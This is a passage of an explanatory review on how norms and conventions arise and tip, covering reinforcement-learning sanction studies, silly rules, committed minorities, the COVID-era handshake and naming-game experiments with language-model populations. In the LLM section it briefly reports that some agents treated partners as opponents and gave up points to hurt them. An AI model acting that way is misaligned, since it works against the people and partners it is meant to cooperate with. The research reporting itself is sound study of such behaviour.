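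Some groups settled on blue by chance. If the agents planted blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the habit grew into a norm. Every agent earns 1 point per berry in an all-blue field, whereas in an all-red field half the agents would earn 2 and the rest would still earn 1. An all-blue field is therefore worse for half the group and no better for the rest, though it may still be better than a field in which agents keep replanting each other's berries. This norm is a mild version of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else".

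Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variations of the design in the apple environment. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still earned more than the comparison groups, but less than agents with the full public record. The classifiers also had to stop learning partway through training, because otherwise earnings rose sharply and then fell again. The researchers are not sure why, but one possibility is that once punishment has made an offence rare, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval, so the offence returns.

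### What pointless rules reveal

Similarly, when everyone obeys a rule, people rarely see what happens to someone who breaks it, and they may start to wonder whether anyone would still enforce it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that pointless rules help people find out.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips. The men used nine of those arrows and shot most of the game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. He is also the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery suggests that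 these practices are norms and not just habits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, and *silly* if it doesn't. They add that silly rules may still mean a great deal to the people who follow them. By this definition, a ban on bright feathers is silly, but a rule to shake hands is important, because someone who offers an elbow instead spoils the greeting for the other person.

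In their model, a group has 100 members, some of whom are punishers. Members meet in pairs of a potential victim and a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small part of their score at every meeting to show that they are punishers. Members can leave for good at any time and get 0 from then on, so if we ignore the points lost to signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. Members have to estimate that share from the bystanders they meet.

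Each member starts out as if it had already seen a certain number of punishers and non-punishers. In a settled group these numbers are 30 and 20, so the member estimates the share of punishers at 60%. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or 59%. To represent a shock to people's confidence, the researchers cut the numbers to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but now a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%. Members may then leave even though the group is as sound as before.

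Silly rules give members more evidence before they decide. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, members can more easily find out, "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" Silly rules come on top of the important ones, so if nine rules out of ten are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to see one. If six of the ten are punishers, the estimate is 7.2/12, which is 60% again, but new evidence would change it much less. On average, only one of the ten meetings puts the member at risk of losing a point to a rule-breaker.

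The researchers simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. In one scenario, members lost confidence although 60% of them were still punishers. About three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 rounds (a round is the time in which a member expects one important meeting), with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all. In another scenario, the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules then broke up within a few rounds, while the others took much longer. Silly rules therefore helped members decide correctly whether to stay.

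These benefits depend on signals that take little from a punisher's payoff and on members being unsure how many others are punishers. If a share *d* of the rules are silly, a punisher has to signal 1/(1 − *d*) times for every important meeting. With 95% silly rules, that is 20 signals, which take away 0.4 points if each one takes 0.02. When 60% of members are punishers, an important meeting is then worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, even to the potential victim. In simulations with a loss of 0.02 per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when members were already confident about the share of punishers, while groups with the fewest kept their size. At 0.0005 points per signal, the 20 signals would take away only 0.01 points.

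The model also assumes that anyone who enforces one rule enforces them all, which seems doubtful for people. If a village mocks people for wearing bright feathers but ignores theft, someone who takes the mockery as a sign that the village also punishes theft will be badly misled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules might make it harder for people to tell whether their group still enforces the important ones.

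### Practice in punishing

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different benefit of silly rules. In their experiment, agents had to learn both to enforce a rule and to obey it. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, looked for berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had harmed it.

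The researchers trained populations under three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating a pink berry marked an agent with a colour that only the others could see. In the third, eating one kind of harmless berry did the same. Agents could punish each other with a beam, in which case the user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the user also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group still lost 20 points, the value of five ordinary berries.

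Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo on pink berries, because punishment then came soon after the mistake. With the taboo, the group earned more reward overall, even after subtracting what it lost through punishment.

Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further for a while. The researchers divided training into ten stages, and the groups with two taboos earned significantly more than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. (The difference in the sixth stage is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.) At first the agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries, since there were twice as many to avoid, and punished each other more. This gave them practice in recognising, chasing and hitting marked agents, which takes the same skills whichever taboo was broken. Once punishment was quick and reliable, agents learned faster what not to eat.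 Later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the groups with one taboo.

To check this explanation, the researchers stopped the agents' learning and put them one at a time in a room containing only one object. Agents trained with both taboos were more reluctant to approach a poisonous berry and quicker to punish a marked agent. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in the 15 populations with two taboos (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

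Agents also lost unusually little by following the pointless taboo, because berries were plentiful and it ruled out only one harmless colour out of 24. The loss from a taboo on a staple food could easily outweigh the benefit of the practice. The researchers also supplied the marks and the reward for punishing, so the experiment doesn't explain why anyone would start to enforce a silly rule. They acknowledge that higher group earnings don't show that this is why such rules evolved in human societies.

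Both studies imply that silly rules should be most useful in groups that are new or unsettled. In the earlier model, the rules burden the group without helping it once members are confident that others will punish. In the later one, their advantage disappears once agents have learned to enforce and obey. Old and stable societies also have plenty of silly rules, which is harder to explain, although the rules may still help children and newcomers learn.

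### Sanctions as information

In all these models, a sanction is a gain or a loss. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues first set out a rival account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and developed it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They think people usually act by answering the question "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People answer it by drawing on what they have seen, heard and remembered, and they do not need to compare payoffs.

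Leibo and colleagues model a person as a large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. The model receives a description of the person's situation and any relevant memories, and its continuation is what the person does. In one of their examples, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes more likely to take the banana, without anyone having to assign the prohibition a numerical value.

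A sanction works in the same way. When Ana sees Tom frown at someone who lifts an elbow, her memory of it makes "Ana lifts an elbow" a less likely continuation. A sanction can affect an observer like this even if its target never notices it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister will never hear of it, but the remark may change what the friend thinks prime ministers should do, and perhaps how the friend votes.

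On this account, a norm is a behaviour supported by a convention of approval or disapproval that holds among strangers in general. Frowning at someone who offers an elbow is itself a convention, which people learn by seeing others frown. This gives another explanation for why people take on the burden of punishing. They do it because that is what a person like them does when someone breaks the rule.

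One argument for this view is that payoffs are hard to choose and matter a great deal. In the staircase game, nobody sweeps if a scolding takes away 1.9 points and everybody sweeps if it takes away 2.1, but real scoldings have no point values. The theory also fits the fact that people follow many norms automatically. They keep the right distance in conversation while thinking about something else, and would struggle to state the rule. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to repetition, which turns a remembered rule into a habit that arguments hardly affect.

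They don't deny that incentives influence people, but they claim that their theory can explain everything a payoff theory can and is preferable because it is simpler. Its simplicity is questionable, because a network trained on the writings of a whole culture is a large assumption, and those writings already describe how people respond to rewards. The theory also begins with adults who know their culture, so it explains less about how culture began, as they accept. Like the payoff account, it allows for bad norms. The 2024 version notes that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour.

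### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, because a penalty usually signals disapproval, and disapproval is often a warning that a penalty may follow. Köster and colleagues accept that the punishing beam in their experiment could represent something as slight as a raised eyebrow. A useful test has to separate the effect of the loss itself from the effect of learning that others disapprove.

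*Punish and Voice* describes an experiment using a public-good game, in which people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. Participants could punish each other in one version, send messages in another and do both in a third. Punishment increased cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. In the simplest payoff account, an explained penalty should work no better than an equally large unexplained one. A defender of that account could reply that people can't tell how to avoid the next penalty if they don't know what the last one was for.

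Researchers could also vary the size of the penalty. If payoffs drive behaviour, compliance in the staircase game should jump once the penalty passes 2 points. If sanctions work as information, the size should matter only if it changes what people take the penalty to mean. A tiny fine that everyone regards as a disgrace might then work better than a larger one that looks like a fee. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests also measuring how strongly compliance depends on outside rewards. Even if it didn't depend on them at all, a payoff theorist could still say that people find keeping the norm rewarding in itself.

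A cleaner test would use people who have nothing to gain or lose. Suppose someone on her last day in a town overhears someone criticise a stranger for lifting an elbow, and then greets another traveller where no local can see them. The locals can't punish her for her greeting, and the criticism doesn't help her predict what the traveller will do. If she is still less likely to lift an elbow because of the criticism, the result would favour Leibo and colleagues' account.

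Language models provide a different kind of evidence because they come closest to acting by pattern completion alone. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among established models that shared their reasoning only with those who followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A newcomer that broke the rule got the reply "No response." The established models also had personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these along with the rule, even when a habit was as burdensome as writing a sonnet before answering a question within a 200-word limit. Extra components designed to focus on sanctions reduced the copying of habits but did not stop it.

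Children copy pointless actions too, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they do so less when copying has a downside. The comparison with the newcomer is imperfect, because the newcomer was a small model that relied on other, sometimes stronger, models to work out the rule. Still, children seem better than the model at telling an enforced rule from a mere habit, which is a problem for the theory that people work like language models. The payoff account explains the children's behavior more easily, because a habit with a downside and no reward isn't worth copying.

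## When does a group abandon an established convention?

A group can keep a convention even after a better one becomes available. If everyone in a town shakes hands and the elbow bump becomes the better greeting, the first person to switch is still worse off, so people may keep shaking hands even if they all know they would be better off if everyone bumped elbows.

*The Emergence of Consensus* points out that in most models of consensus, a group that has reached agreement keeps it forever. Real attitudes to unmarried couples and to drugs, however, have changed within decades. In Young's model, rare mistakes eventually move a group to another convention, but this can take an extremely long time. Change can come much sooner if some people use the alternative regardless of what others do. These people are a *committed minority*, and the *critical mass* is the share of the group they must exceed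 to bring everyone else over.

### Ten per cent in the naming game

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) added a committed minority to the naming game with two words. The committed agents always say "elbow" and never learn another word. Everyone else starts out knowing only "shake" and follows the usual rules.

Let *c* be the share of committed agents, and let *s*, *e* and *b* again be the shares who know only "shake", only "elbow" and both, now leaving out the committed agents. Then *s* changes at the rate

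−*se* + *b*² + *sb* − *cs*,

which is the equation for the ordinary game with one new term, for handshakers who learn "elbow" from a committed speaker. The equation for *e* gains the term 3*cb*/2. An agent who knows both words drops "shake" after hearing "elbow" from a committed agent. The same happens when it speaks to a committed agent and picks "elbow", which it does half the time.

The group stays where it is if both rates are zero. Writing *z* for the share who still know "shake" (*s* + *b*) and solving for *c* gives

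*c* = 2(1 − *z*)(*z*² + *z* − 1)/(1 + *z*).

With a minority of 5%, the group balances at a *z* of about 94%, so nearly everyone outside the minority still knows "shake". The right-hand side peaks at 9.79%, when *z* is about 81%. If the minority is larger than that, the old word cannot survive at any balance, and the whole group moves to "elbow". The change is abrupt. Just below the threshold, 65% of the group still know only "shake", so an observer would see little sign that a slightly larger minority would win.

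A minority below the threshold also wins eventually, because any finite group will at some point have a long enough run of luck. But the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so each extra hundred agents multiply it by the same factor. Above the threshold, the wait grows only logarithmically, so doubling the group adds a fixed amount of time.

The threshold is low partly because naming-game agents switch so easily. An agent that knows only "shake" learns "elbow" the first time it hears it, and drops "shake" if it hears "elbow" again the next time. People who lose money by guessing wrong might want more evidence before switching.

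### A quarter in the laboratory

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested when groups abandon a convention, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Participants played the face-naming game from Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment, gaining 10 cents for each match and losing 10 cents for each mismatch, though their totals could not fall below zero. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all began entering the same alternative, such as "Mary", and continued until the end. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

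The groups came in five pairs, each with one group whose minority was below 25% and one whose minority was 25% to 31%. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. All five larger minorities succeeded. When the game stopped, those of 25% to 27% had persuaded between 72% and 100% of the other players, and the minority of 31% had persuaded everyone. In one pair, the successful minority had one more member than the unsuccessful one.

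Across the ten groups, every minority that made up 21% or less of its group failed and every minority that made up 25% or more succeeded, so the critical mass in this game was probably somewhere between the two. Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues emphasise that they do not expect 25% to hold everywhere.

### Why a quarter can be enough

Players saw only the names their own partners typed. If they had seen everyone's choices, they should have kept the old name until half the group had dropped it, because both names paid the same. In Centola and colleagues' model, each player remembers a limited number of recent partners and chooses the name most of them chose. The model fits the players' behavior best when they remember about twelve partners, and it then predicts about 80% of their choices.

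Small samples vary a lot. Suppose a quarter of a large town always bumps elbows, and everyone else does what most of their last twelve partners did. On average, three of those twelve will have bumped elbows, but for 1.4% of people it will be seven or more, and for another 4% it will be exactly six. If a coin toss settles ties, about 3.4% of the others will now bump elbows, which raises the town's share of elbow bumps from 25% to nearly 28%. At that share, more than 5% of the others will bump elbows, which raises the share again, and so on until everyone does. If the minority is only 20%, the process stalls with fewer than 2% of the others bumping elbows at any one time. The threshold in this calculation is 24.2%, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations of large groups.

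Longer memories give agents a more reliable sample of how others behave, which favours the old convention. In simulations, a minority of slightly more than 10% was enough to overturn the convention when agents remembered only four partners, but it took 40% when they remembered 100.

The experiment doesn't show where a committed minority comes from, because the researchers told the confederates to act as one. Doing so would lose them money at first. In a group of 24 with six committed members, each of the six would initially lose more than five cents a round on average, while the others would gain nearly five.

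### Who goes first?

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let participants start the change themselves. In 54 groups, most of them with 20 members, random pairs repeatedly chose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so every group settled on it. Then, in each period, each person who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of having their payoffs switched to favour green, until everyone preferred green. Mismatched choices were penalised, and the penalty was larger for the person whose colour was less common, so the first people to leave blue lost the most.

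Let *g* be what a person gains by choosing the colour they prefer, *f* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of people choosing green. If the penalty is *f* times the share who chose the other colour, someone who picks green can expect to lose *f*(1 − *q*)² and someone who picks blue can expect to lose *fq*². Green is then the better choice for a person who prefers it if

*q* > ½ − *g*/(2*f*).

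Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold. They set it at 43% in their basic version and lowered it to 30% by raising the gain or to 23% by reducing the penalty.

Someone still has to choose green before it pays. Andreoni and colleagues assume people do this if they expect it to bring the change forward by enough rounds. By their formula, the first person to switch must expect to speed up the change by more than six rounds when the threshold is 43%, but by only one and a half when it is 30%. Given the expectations they estimated from people's choices, about 1% of people would go first at the higher threshold and 55% at the lower one. A group of 20 would therefore usually have nobody willing to start at the higher threshold and about eleven people at the lower one.

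| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
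| Reward for those who switched first, if green won | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. It also predicts the outcomes of all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups.

Groups that set their own penalties mostly stayed with a colour that nearly everyone had come to dislike. Members raised the penalties over time, especially after suffering from a mismatch. This discouraged the deviations that led to mismatches, but it also kept the group from switching. Getting information faster didn't help groups change either. Members made fewer attempts, probably because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue.

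The poll worked much better, although everyone already knew how fast preferences were changing. It probably helped because all the members saw the result at once and could expect each other to act on it, so common knowledge seems to make a difference here. Sweden used the same principle in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers had to stop at 4.50 one morning, cross slowly to the other side and continue at 5.00 (Efferson, 2021, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*).

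Efferson warns that driving on one side of the road is almost too good an example of a convention, because hardly anyone cares which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one. Change is harder when people tie a behaviour to their identity. If one group refuses to wear face masks because another group wears them, persuading more of the second group to wear them may strengthen the first group's refusal, and there may be no tipping point.

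People who started a change in the experiment tended to be more willing to take risks and less fond of conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded.

### Why estimates range from 0.3% to 40%

Estimates of the critical mass outside the laboratory vary widely. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage in which a minority of 0.3% could impose its choice. It also cites studies of gender conventions, mostly in corporate leadership, that suggest a critical mass of 30% or nearly 40%.

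These percentages measure different things. The studies of leadership count women, but not all women are committed to changing how their organisation works, and some men may be. Centola and colleagues counted only people who never gave in. Andreoni and colleagues' thresholds include everyone who has left the old convention, for whatever reason.

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and finds an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, within a range of 10% to 43%. It defines the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption accelerates most, which differs from the size of a committed minority. It counts a case as tipping only if a minority grew into a majority, so its average is little help in estimating how often a minority of a quarter fails to become a majority.

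Some of the variation is probably real, because people differ in how readily they drop one convention for another. Iacopini and colleagues changed the naming game so that a successful meeting makes people forget their other words only some of the time. They ran it on records of who met whom among 327 people at a French high school, with one person (0.3% of the group) committed to a new word. When people forgot their other words after about a third of successes, that person converted everybody in 95% of the runs. In a comparison run where people always forgot, the new word did not spread.

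Reluctance to change helps the minority, probably because the old word survives when people who have just learned the new one soon forget it. If people remember both words, the new one stays in use and the committed minority keeps spreading it. But if people are too reluctant, neither word takes over. With a committed minority of 3%, the new word took over when people forgot their other words after 41% of successes, but at 28% both words remained in use. This makes tiny critical masses more believable for spelling and vocabulary, where people often know two forms for years, than for greetings, where they have to choose one on the spot.

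In these simulations, people also met in groups, and a group could settle on a word only if everyone listening already knew it. The minority did better in very small or very large groups than in medium-sized ones.

Estimates of how large a minority must be to change a convention also depend on how long researchers watch. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents that move around a network while the others copy the majority of their neighbours. In many versions of the simulation, the committed agents always won eventually, and movement did the most to speed them up. A minority that seems too small after 45 rounds, about the length of Centola and colleagues' trials, might therefore succeed with more time.

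### The handshake in the pandemic

People stopped shaking hands in early 2020 because COVID-19 made the handshake risky for everyone at the same time, not because of a committed minority. Suppose a mutual handshake is normally worth 2 points but now carries a risk of infection that people value at −3. If Tom offers his hand, Ana gets −1 if she shakes it and 0 if she declines. Shaking hands is no longer an equilibrium, so she should stop even if everyone else continues, and no critical mass is needed.

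The handshake could disappear much faster than a new greeting replaced it. Matschke and Rieger (2020), in *Kisses, Handshakes, COVID-19*, cite a national survey in which 90% of Germans were already avoiding handshakes in March 2020. But people were using many different substitutes. Harvard Gazette's *Wither the handshake?* mentions fist bumps, peace signs, nods and foot taps. The epidemiologist William Hanage thought even the elbow bump brought people too close and recommended the Hindu *namaste*, a slight bow with the palms together.

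Politicians had trouble following their own advice. Julia Katila, Yumei Gan and Marjorie Harness Goodwin analysed recordings of greetings that went wrong, which Tampere University's *COVID-19 makes people practise body language* (2021) describes. All three of its examples are from March 2020:

- The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, announced that people would stop shaking hands and then shook the hand of the scientist Jaap van Dissel. When van Dissel showed his disapproval, Rutte grabbed him by the arm to apologise, which broke the rule again.
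- At a White House event, Donald Trump held out a hand to a businessman, Bruce Greenstein, who lifted an elbow. Trump then switched to an elbow too and said that he liked it.
- Angela Merkel offered her hand to her interior minister, Ernst Seehofer, who declined it with an apologetic look. She stepped back and raised her hand, and the people around them laughed.

Rutte can hardly have forgotten a rule he had just announced, so his mistake is good evidence that shaking hands is partly automatic. Trump and Greenstein chose different greetings, which gives both players nothing in the greeting game, and one of them fixed the mismatch by switching to the other's greeting. All three pairs used laughter, gestures or an apology to smooth over the awkwardness. The researchers chose these few filmed cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

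Researchers in Basel recorded everyday greetings over an extended period. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Hugs, Interrupted*, people at first hesitated over handshakes and hugs but still completed them, later refused them, and finally gave them up. Some groups adopted foot bumps or air hugs, but others remained unsure. After watching two people bump elbows, one woman asked whether this was the new style and whether people still hugged, but nobody knew.

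### What people told the surveys

Matschke and Rieger asked people at Trier University in Germany about their greetings in April 2020, during the lockdown, and again in September, when there were few infections. The figures cover 200 people in April and 126 in September.

| Shaking hands | Now (April) | Now (September) | After the pandemic (April) | After the pandemic (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
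| As before | 0.5% | 2.4% | 44.2% | 42.4% |
| Less often | 4.6% | 17.6% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Only in exceptional cases | 18.3% | 46.4% | 13.2% | 14.4% |
| Not at all | 76.6% | 33.6% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

In September, 80% of the respondents still shook hands only in exceptional cases or not at all, although far fewer refused completely than before. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in stating that handshakes soon became common again. The abstract also reports that around 57% planned to change their greetings permanently, but most of them only meant to shake hands less often. Fewer than one in five planned to stop altogether or to make handshakes an exception.

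Most respondents were students, and nearly two thirds or more were women. Matschke and Rieger argue that this skew matters little, because age and student status did not significantly affect answers. A nationally representative survey from October 2020 also found that 89% of Germans always or frequently avoided handshakes.

Americans' answers about the future of handshakes depended heavily on the question. *Will Americans go back to shaking hands after coronavirus?* (Bruce, 2020) reports that 47% expected to shake hands again after the pandemic, 25% did not and 28% didn't know. In a survey the following month, 54% agreed that they would be "happy to never shake someone's hand again" (The Washington Times, 2020). Someone can be happy to give up handshakes and still expect to return to them because others will.

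*It's not just you—the world is beginning to rethink the handshake* (Warner, 2022) reports Ipsos polling on how people usually greet each other. In the United States, 51% said they had routinely shaken hands before the pandemic. About a quarter were doing so in June 2021, and only 18% preferred a handshake in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The first figure relies on memory and is lower than one might expect for a supposedly universal greeting. In Britain and Germany, more people than before said they planned to return to greetings that involve touch.

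Memory is also a problem in the British surveys. In December 2021, 62% of people said they shook hands less than before the pandemic, according to The Independent. But when YouGov asked Britons to compare their behaviour with the height of the pandemic, 37% still said they shook hands less. Since hardly anyone was supposed to shake hands then, many of these people were probably comparing their behaviour with the time before the pandemic.

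Later figures are rare, but in a January and February 2025 survey reported in *COVID-19* (2025) by Ireland's Central Statistics Office, 25% of people said they tried to avoid shaking hands. So most people were no longer avoiding it, although the survey does not show how often they shook hands. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions the end of handshaking alongside the turn against smoking in public, but the handshake seems to have largely recovered.

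### Why did the handshake come back?

The simplest explanation for the handshake's return is that the risk of infection fell and the old payoffs returned. The timing supports this, since handshakes increased in Trier when infections were low, and fewer Americans preferred them when Omicron was spreading. But risk is only part of the explanation, because most people in Trier still avoided handshakes during a September when infections were low. Lower risk also explains only why people *could* shake hands again. If everybody had settled on the elbow bump, that would have been an equilibrium too, and returning to the handshake would have required a critical mass of people to switch back.

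If no single greeting had replaced the handshake, there was no such majority to overcome. Suppose 30% of a town has gone back to shaking hands, the rest are split equally among elbow bumps, fist bumps, waves and nods, and any matching pair of greetings is equally good. Ana does best to offer a hand, even though 70% of her partners would do something else, because each substitute is used by only 17.5% of the town. The variety of greetings reported fits this explanation well. A proper test would compare places where one substitute became dominant with places where none did, but none of these surveys makes that comparison.

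Habit is harder to assess because it could favour either shaking hands or avoiding it. Rutte's slip shows that the old habit persisted early in the pandemic. By December 2021, a YouGov journalist quoted in ITV's *Britons now less likely to shake hands and hug people* (2021) suggested that avoiding handshakes had also become a habit. In Trier, 46% of those who planned a lasting change gave new habits as a reason. If old habits were the main cause of the return, people who had shaken hands for decades should have been keener to resume than the young, but in Bruce's figures, 48% of baby boomers expected to shake hands again, barely more than the 45% of millennials. This is only weak evidence that habit wasn't the main cause, since people may not foresee what they will do automatically.

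The handshake may also have been a focal point, a greeting that two people can fall back on when they don't know what to do because both remember it. This explanation predicts nearly the same behaviour as habit, and the surveys can't separate the two. Recordings might, because people acting from habit should shake hands at once, while people using the handshake as a focal point should hesitate and look at each other first.

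Another possibility is that the substitutes were worse greetings because they lost some of the meaning of touch. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that fist bumps and elbow taps look slightly aggressive, and that people laugh as they do them to show that they mean well. The head of Ipsos's digital business interpreted the rise in Britain and Germany as a wish for physical contact. If a handshake is worth twice as much as an elbow bump, only a third of the town has to use it for it to take over again. But people don't all value the touch equally. About half of Americans said they would happily give up handshakes, and women were much less likely than men to expect to resume them (37% against 58%).

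Social pressure also played a part. LBC's *Nearly quarter of Brits have had physical contact 'to be polite'* (2021) reports that 21% of 4,000 British adults had hugged someone, shaken hands or had other physical contact out of politeness during the first year of the pandemic, despite worrying about infection. Because the handshake was also a social norm, it could survive some loss of its usefulness as a convention. Some people may also have shaken hands to show that they thought the danger was exaggerated. In Trier, people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more likely than others to shake hands in September 2020, but not in April.

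A quarter of Irish adults try to avoid handshakes, yet the handshake has survived. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, a minority of about that size changed the name a group used for a face. The Irish adults differ from the confederates in that experiment in two ways. Many of them may still take a hand that someone holds out, whereas the confederates always refused to use the old name. The Irish adults also have no agreed alternative. If some nod, some wave and some bump fists, no other greeting comes close to a quarter of encounters.

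## Do populations of language models form conventions?

In most of the simulations described so far, researchers wrote the rule by which an agent chose a word or a greeting. A language model instead continues a text it is given, called a *prompt*, and nobody has specified how it should react to a run of mismatches. Researchers can therefore use groups of language models to test whether conventions form among agents that nobody designed to form them.

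### Twenty-four copies of one model

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. The agents in each group were all copies of the same model. They tested four older models: Llama-2-70b-Chat from 2023, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June version) from 2024.

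At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained these rules, the letters in a fresh random order, and a record of the agent's last five encounters. The agent had to choose a letter for "Player 1" in a game with "Player 2", where each player wants as many points as possible. It couldn't tell from the prompt that its partner kept changing or that a larger group existed.

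Most early encounters failed, and several letters were about equally popular before one took over. Groups of the three newer models agreed by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. Groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

When Ashery and colleagues quizzed the agents on the rules and the record of play, they usually got more than 80% of the answers right, but Llama 2 often miscounted how many times a player had used a letter. Some agents treated the partnership as a contest and gave up points to hurt their partner.

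### How a neutral agent comes to favour one letter

In the original naming game, every word has the same chance of winning if all appear at the same time, but among the language models, some letters won far more often than others. This was partly because agents favored certain letters from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their groups always settled on A.

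Groups also showed what Ashery and colleagues call *collective bias*, a tendency to settle on one option more often than their members' separate first choices would predict. When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents of all four models picked M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet groups settled on M in 40 of 40 cases for Llama 3, 40 of 40 for Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 for Llama 2 and 26 of 40 for Claude.

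To find out why, the researchers recorded which letter a Llama 3.1 agent chose after different histories. In its second encounter, the agent almost always repeated a letter that had just matched its partner's and dropped one that had not. It still had no clear preference between letters, picking M 48.7% of the time, but by its third encounter it picked M 56.3% of the time. The table rearranges the researchers' results to show how often the agent chose the letter its latest partner had used.

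| First two encounters | Picks M if the latest partner picked M | Picks Q if the latest partner picked Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, changing letter in between | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches on the same letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated M and Q the same would have equal figures in each row. After two mismatches, this agent followed its partner to M far more readily than to Q. That row alone accounts for nearly four fifths of the bias towards M.

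Later encounters strengthen the bias toward M. If 56.3% of choices are M and partners choose independently, about 32% of encounters are matches on M and 19% are matches on Q. Agents nearly always repeat a choice that matched, so more agents stick with M than with Q, and everyone's next partner is more likely to pick M.

The table helps explain the collective bias because its figures describe single agents. Each agent was already biased, but the bias appears only once the agent has something to remember, so a test of first moves can't detect it. Testing second moves would not have helped either, because the agents then leaned slightly towards Q, which lost.

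The evidence is also stronger for some cases than for others. A split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time by chance. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob", but they chose F over J only 24 times out of 40, which could easily be luck.

Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. They gave it two random strings of characters. It showed no preference at first, but by the second encounter it picked one of them 63% of the time, so training to follow instructions can't be the only source of the bias.

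### From one committed agent to sixteen

The same lopsidedness affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started groups with every agent using one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
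|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
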